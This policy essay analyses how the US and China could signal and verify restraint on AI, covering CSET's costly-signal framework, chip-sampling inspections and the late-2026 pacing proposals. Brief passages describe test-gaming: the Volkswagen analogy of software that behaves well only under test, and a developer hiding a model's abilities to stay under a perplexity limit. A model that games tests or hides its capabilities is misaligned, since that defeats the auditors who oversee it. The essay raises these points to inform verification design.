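By the end of 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither could verify the other's promises about AI. Researchers had been working on this problem for several years. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET brief that was one of the first attempts to apply Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI.

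| Kind of cost | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration rules, investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

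Most of these proposals would probably reassure a rival less than their names suggest. A vote at the United Nations constrains a government only if someone will penalize it for reversing its position. A testing facility costs a hostile government as much as a benign one, so building one doesn't show which kind a government is. A developer that builds interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, spends more at first and may recover the money when customers trust its products. But it can do so whether or not its government keeps its promises to other countries, so the expense doesn't deter the government from breaking them. Chip accounting looks more useful, mainly because outsiders could learn a lot from the accounts if they were allowed to see them.

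CSET also examined American promises to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into AI. It warned that these promises could cause a rift with partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. They are also of little help to a Chinese analyst, because they mostly concern how a country's government and companies treat its own citizens.

Imbrie and colleagues' example from industry was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. They counted this as an installment cost and thought it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have caused. (Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the brief.) However, competitors can't see a model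 that a company keeps to itself, so they may learn of this kind of restraint only after it is over.

### Promises about military AI

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the 2023 version kept its main rule, which is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban any weapon, but senior officials have to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

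In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version said humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that the first group of other states joined in November 2023 omitted this, a year before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima.

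A hostile government could accept both documents without giving up much. An army that planned to use autonomous weapons aggressively would still want to test them and switch off the ones that malfunctioned, and "appropriate" could cover almost any degree of autonomy. Foreign observers can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approves its targets, and a software update could change that overnight. A president can abandon either document without asking Congress. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign another declaration on military AI that 35 countries supported.

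These documents may still help prevent misunderstandings. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of an accident when an AI system caused it than when a person did. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. So a government has good reason to tell rivals which decisions it leaves to machines. But a promise of human control could make an accident worse. If a drone fires by mistake, a rival that believed the promise will conclude that somebody ordered the attack.

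### What a rival would need to check

Brundage focuses more on what outsiders can find out than on what a sender gives up. His essay argues that companies and armies cut corners on safety partly because they expect their rivals to do so, and that better evidence would make it easier for everyone to be cautious. He proposes working out what information outsiders need, tracking computing power closely enough to rule out large secret projects, combining inspections with domestic regulation and whistleblower rewards, funding research on all of this, and running public trials. He deliberately excludes economic harm from his definition of "benign", so even if the plan worked perfectly, it would not reassure a country that mainly fears losing its industries to American AI.

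A rival would have to check the models it knows about, look for models it doesn't know about, and track the chips that could train more.

A rival government needs to know that a developer's tests were honest and that the model tested is the one in use. Brundage cites Volkswagen as a warning, because it sold cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A neutral auditor could examine the evidence and confirm a developer's claims without passing on the details. The two governments would first have to find an auditor they both trusted.

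**Hidden models.** A government can open one laboratory to visitors and keep another secret, as Petrovsky may have suspected when he toured the former American weapons facilities. Brundage suggests an international version of the rewards that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reporting financial fraud. Anyone who exposed a secret data centre, or reported that a company had shown auditors the wrong model, would receive a large payment. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from an insider, Pasechnik. Brundage acknowledges that rewards could encourage false reports, spread dangerous technology and endanger whistleblowers. An engineer who told a foreign body about a secret military project would risk prosecution as a spy in either country.

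**Computing power.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking large training runs. AI chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a detailed log of the training, and inspectors would repeat short sections of it to check whether the logged training produced the snapshots.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of the chips in a large data centre for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the probability that they miss all the chips used for the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. They would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the developer, whether the data centre had ten thousand chips or a million.

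But sampling can't detect a banned run on chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit's method also depends on tracking chips from the factory. Brundage noted in 2024 that the American agency responsible for finding smuggled chips had very little money and that China was trying to build its own supply chain. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given model requires, so a limit that catches every dangerous project today may miss some in two years.

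Inspections could also reveal a country's secrets. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. A log detailed enough to prove what a developer trained might also show a rival how to train it. OpenAI published figures on its models' progress in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this, though a defence ministry might well disagree.

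Some areas of research carry less of this risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas by whether joint work would make AI more dangerous in general, help the rival more than oneself, leak secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is riskier, because the tests can contain sensitive information.

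Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

Brundage models his proposed public trial on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, the 1974 treaty that the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking entered into force. Brundage imagines that armies might one day test each other's AI systems, but he would start with companies. Verifying AI will probably be harder, because the 1988 teams only had to agree on the size of an explosion, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

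### Three proposals in one day

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the British prime minister all published proposals for restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit would make a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, and that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training turns it into a useful assistant.

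OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, each of which developers could pass only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between governments that humans must always keep control of AI.

| Proposal | Sender | Cost to the sender | Who could check it | How to undo it |
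|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | One model arrives later, while other research continues | Staff and outside evaluators in the company | Start training |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | The same people | End the experiment |
| Amodei's proposed law | The US government, if Congress passes it | Two or three months' use of each much stronger model in such research | Evaluators and a federal agency | Repeal or lax enforcement |
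| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that adopt them | Depends on where they set the limits | Not yet decided | Ignore or relax a limit |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, then other governments | Little so far | Independent checks, still to be designed | Withdraw or stop complying |

#### What Anthropic gave up

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set back all of Anthropic's work by six weeks, it would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead.

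The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than 2% of a six-month lead. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is short because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and will have better ones when training starts.

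Both figures could be right, because a late product can cost a company a lot of money without changing when AI becomes dangerous. But even the commercial cost is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were reacting to the whole essay, but they don't seem to have thought Anthropic was giving up much.

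The 14-day wait sounds like a smaller sacrifice than the delay, but it may matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic always kept to it, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

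In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his September essay that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm his.

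Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. This seems a fair complaint if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A small step can still signal caution if a less careful company would refuse to take it, but a two-week wait is so minor that most companies could probably accept it for the publicity.

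Anthropic's position in the market gives a sceptic another reason to doubt its motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for everyone to slow down. A leader often has the least to lose from a general freeze, an objection Moscow raised to Eisenhower's offer to stop nuclear tests. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its motives than its call for a general slowdown, because the delay gives competitors time to catch up.

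Foreign governments would struggle to verify such restraint. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could probably see whether a training run had begun, but Beijing would have to trust people whom Anthropic had let in and who might be American.

A rival government would also have to decide whether to treat a company's restraint as evidence about the United States. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. An analyst who thinks this way might count Anthropic's models as part of America's strength but dismiss Anthropic's delay as one company's decision, since Washington didn't order it and OpenAI and Google didn't join it.

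#### A promise that lasted 29 months

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said such commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

This roughly fits the theory of tying hands when the penalty for breaking a promise is small. Competition made the promise harder to keep, but it was also the main reason for wanting one. Anthropic faced criticism for withdrawing the promise but still sold shares to the public later that year. A foreign analyst who had used the 2023 policy to predict Anthropic's behavior in a close race would have been wrong.

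Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly ignoring its policy. Nine months later it delayed a training run, although the old promise no longer bound it. The delay is some evidence that its managers still worry about safety, but it doesn't show what they will do in 2027 if a competitor moves ahead.

A law like the one Amodei proposes would be harder to drop, because Congress would have to repeal it and competitors would have to obey it too. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. This would give state governments and courts some power to restrain companies even if federal regulators lost interest. Chinese analysts would want to know whether the waiting period applied to models that the armed forces and intelligence agencies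 used. They would also notice that Amodei supports three bills on chips alongside the law.

#### A limit on prediction

OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge because it doesn't say where the limits would be. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Pachocki has at least suggested measuring them by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would prohibit training a model below a certain perplexity.

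Perplexity can measure progress even in models that score almost full marks on ordinary tests. It is also a single number that two rivals could compare. The Joint Verification Experiment had such a number, but AI safety mostly lacks one. However, a developer could cheat by making a capable model's perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite.

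An auditor would notice that trick, but smaller ones could work. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and its developer lowers the probability it gives to a few harmless words, which make up 1% of the text, from one in ten to one in a billion. Its perplexity rises to about 12. The model is nearly as useful but looks worse, so it might stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. That would require much deeper access than checking a single number.

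Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models on tasks such as writing code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well at prediction but scored 127 and 149 on a broader measure of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

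Such a limit might also be easy to reverse. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company that broke or relaxed its limit could quickly return to near its original path. A rival that understood this would see the limit as a smaller sacrifice and would worry about what happened afterwards. Almost every plan for slowing AI has some version of this problem. Although Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods, they still support the proposal because it would gain some time and companies could improve the standard later.

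The proposal doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company has stayed within its limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their figures, which put them at a disadvantage if competitors learned from the data. But unless outsiders can repeat the measurements, readers in Beijing have to take the companies' word for the results.

#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China are both members. Britain is also less likely than either to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, so its proposal may look less like a trick to hold a rival back. Beijing could still object that Britain is a close American ally.

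Britain has given up little so far. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI law, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If Britain first required companies to report incidents and admit independent inspectors, other governments could see how the rules worked. This would be more useful as a demonstration than as a sacrifice, because most of the companies building the most capable models are American or Chinese. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.)

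### Bargain first or move first?

Burnham's idea of negotiating first and limiting AI second appeals to many negotiators. If a state limits its own AI before talks begin, its rival gets the benefit for nothing and has less reason to offer anything in return. On this view, the United States should keep developing AI at full speed and treat a slowdown as a bargaining chip.

This has Cold War precedents. In 1970 the Nixon administration asked the Senate to keep funding a missile defense system, partly so that American negotiators would have something to trade. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems. But bargaining chips can become too valuable to give up. Henry Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in 1973, partly to trade them away later, and then found that the armed forces wanted to keep them.

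AI could easily follow the cruise missile example. Companies and armies will build products and plans around each new model, and they won't want to lose it. A state can promise not to train its next model, but its researchers will still know how they trained the last one. So by the time talks make progress, the state will no longer be able to offer some of the concessions it could have offered at the start of the race.

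A safety measure also works as a bargaining chip only if the state would really withhold it when its rival refused to reciprocate. The United States can't plausibly threaten to leave its models open to theft, or to stop testing whether they help terrorists, until China protects and tests its own models, because Beijing would know that the United States would mostly be harming itself. The argument for bargaining is therefore strongest for limits that require a real sacrifice, such as a cap on training, which a government might not want if its rival kept going.

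Lifland would have the United States move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he favours talking with China while keeping chip export controls.

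Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe, not about signals. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. If a year of slower progress is enough for that, the United States might be able to slow down without an agreement. Lifland thinks that it would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so in his view China would need to slow down too.

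Before pausing, the United States would have to consider how China would respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mutual slowdown is worth 10 to the United States and that pausing during the talks sets it back 1 whether or not they succeed. If the pause raises the chance of an agreement from 20% to 35%, the expected benefit rises by 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If China relaxes because it already has what it wanted, and the chance falls to 15%, the expected benefit falls by 0.5, for a net loss of 1.5.

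The first result is more likely if Chinese leaders fear AI but suspect that American warnings are a trick. A pause would then address their main objection, at least if it covered military projects. The second is more likely if they mainly fear the American lead. The hostile Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay doesn't show which is the case, because the essay also asked for chip controls.

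A state could also limit itself on condition that its rival does the same. Kennedy's 1963 pledge, the ban on anti-satellite tests that Congress passed in 1985 and the 1992 nuclear testing law all worked roughly like this. The first state takes a limited risk, and its rival knows that cheating will end the arrangement. Lifland's plan similarly lets a state end its restraint, but a state that can resume at any time gives up less, which makes its restraint less convincing.

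Congress might set a waiting period for AI that expires after one year and renew it only if China adopted a comparable rule. But compliance would be especially hard to check. Other countries could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but only people inside an AI laboratory know which model its researchers used on a given day. If suspicion alone were enough to end the arrangement, it probably wouldn't last long.

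Restraint would be safer if it depended on things that both sides can see. The United States could cap the largest training runs as long as China let inspectors take samples from its declared data centres, and offer China the same access in return. Each government would at least know whether the other had let the inspectors in, though it would still have to look for undeclared data centres by other means. The law setting the cap should also name China, so that it wouldn't lapse because of a third country's actions, as the American ban on nuclear tests apparently did when India and Pakistan tested.

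Inspectors would need tools that don't yet exist in a form both governments would accept. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI together. Either government could start funding such tools without slowing its own AI development. Funding them is therefore easy to agree to, but it is weak evidence that a government would let anyone use the tools on its own data centres.
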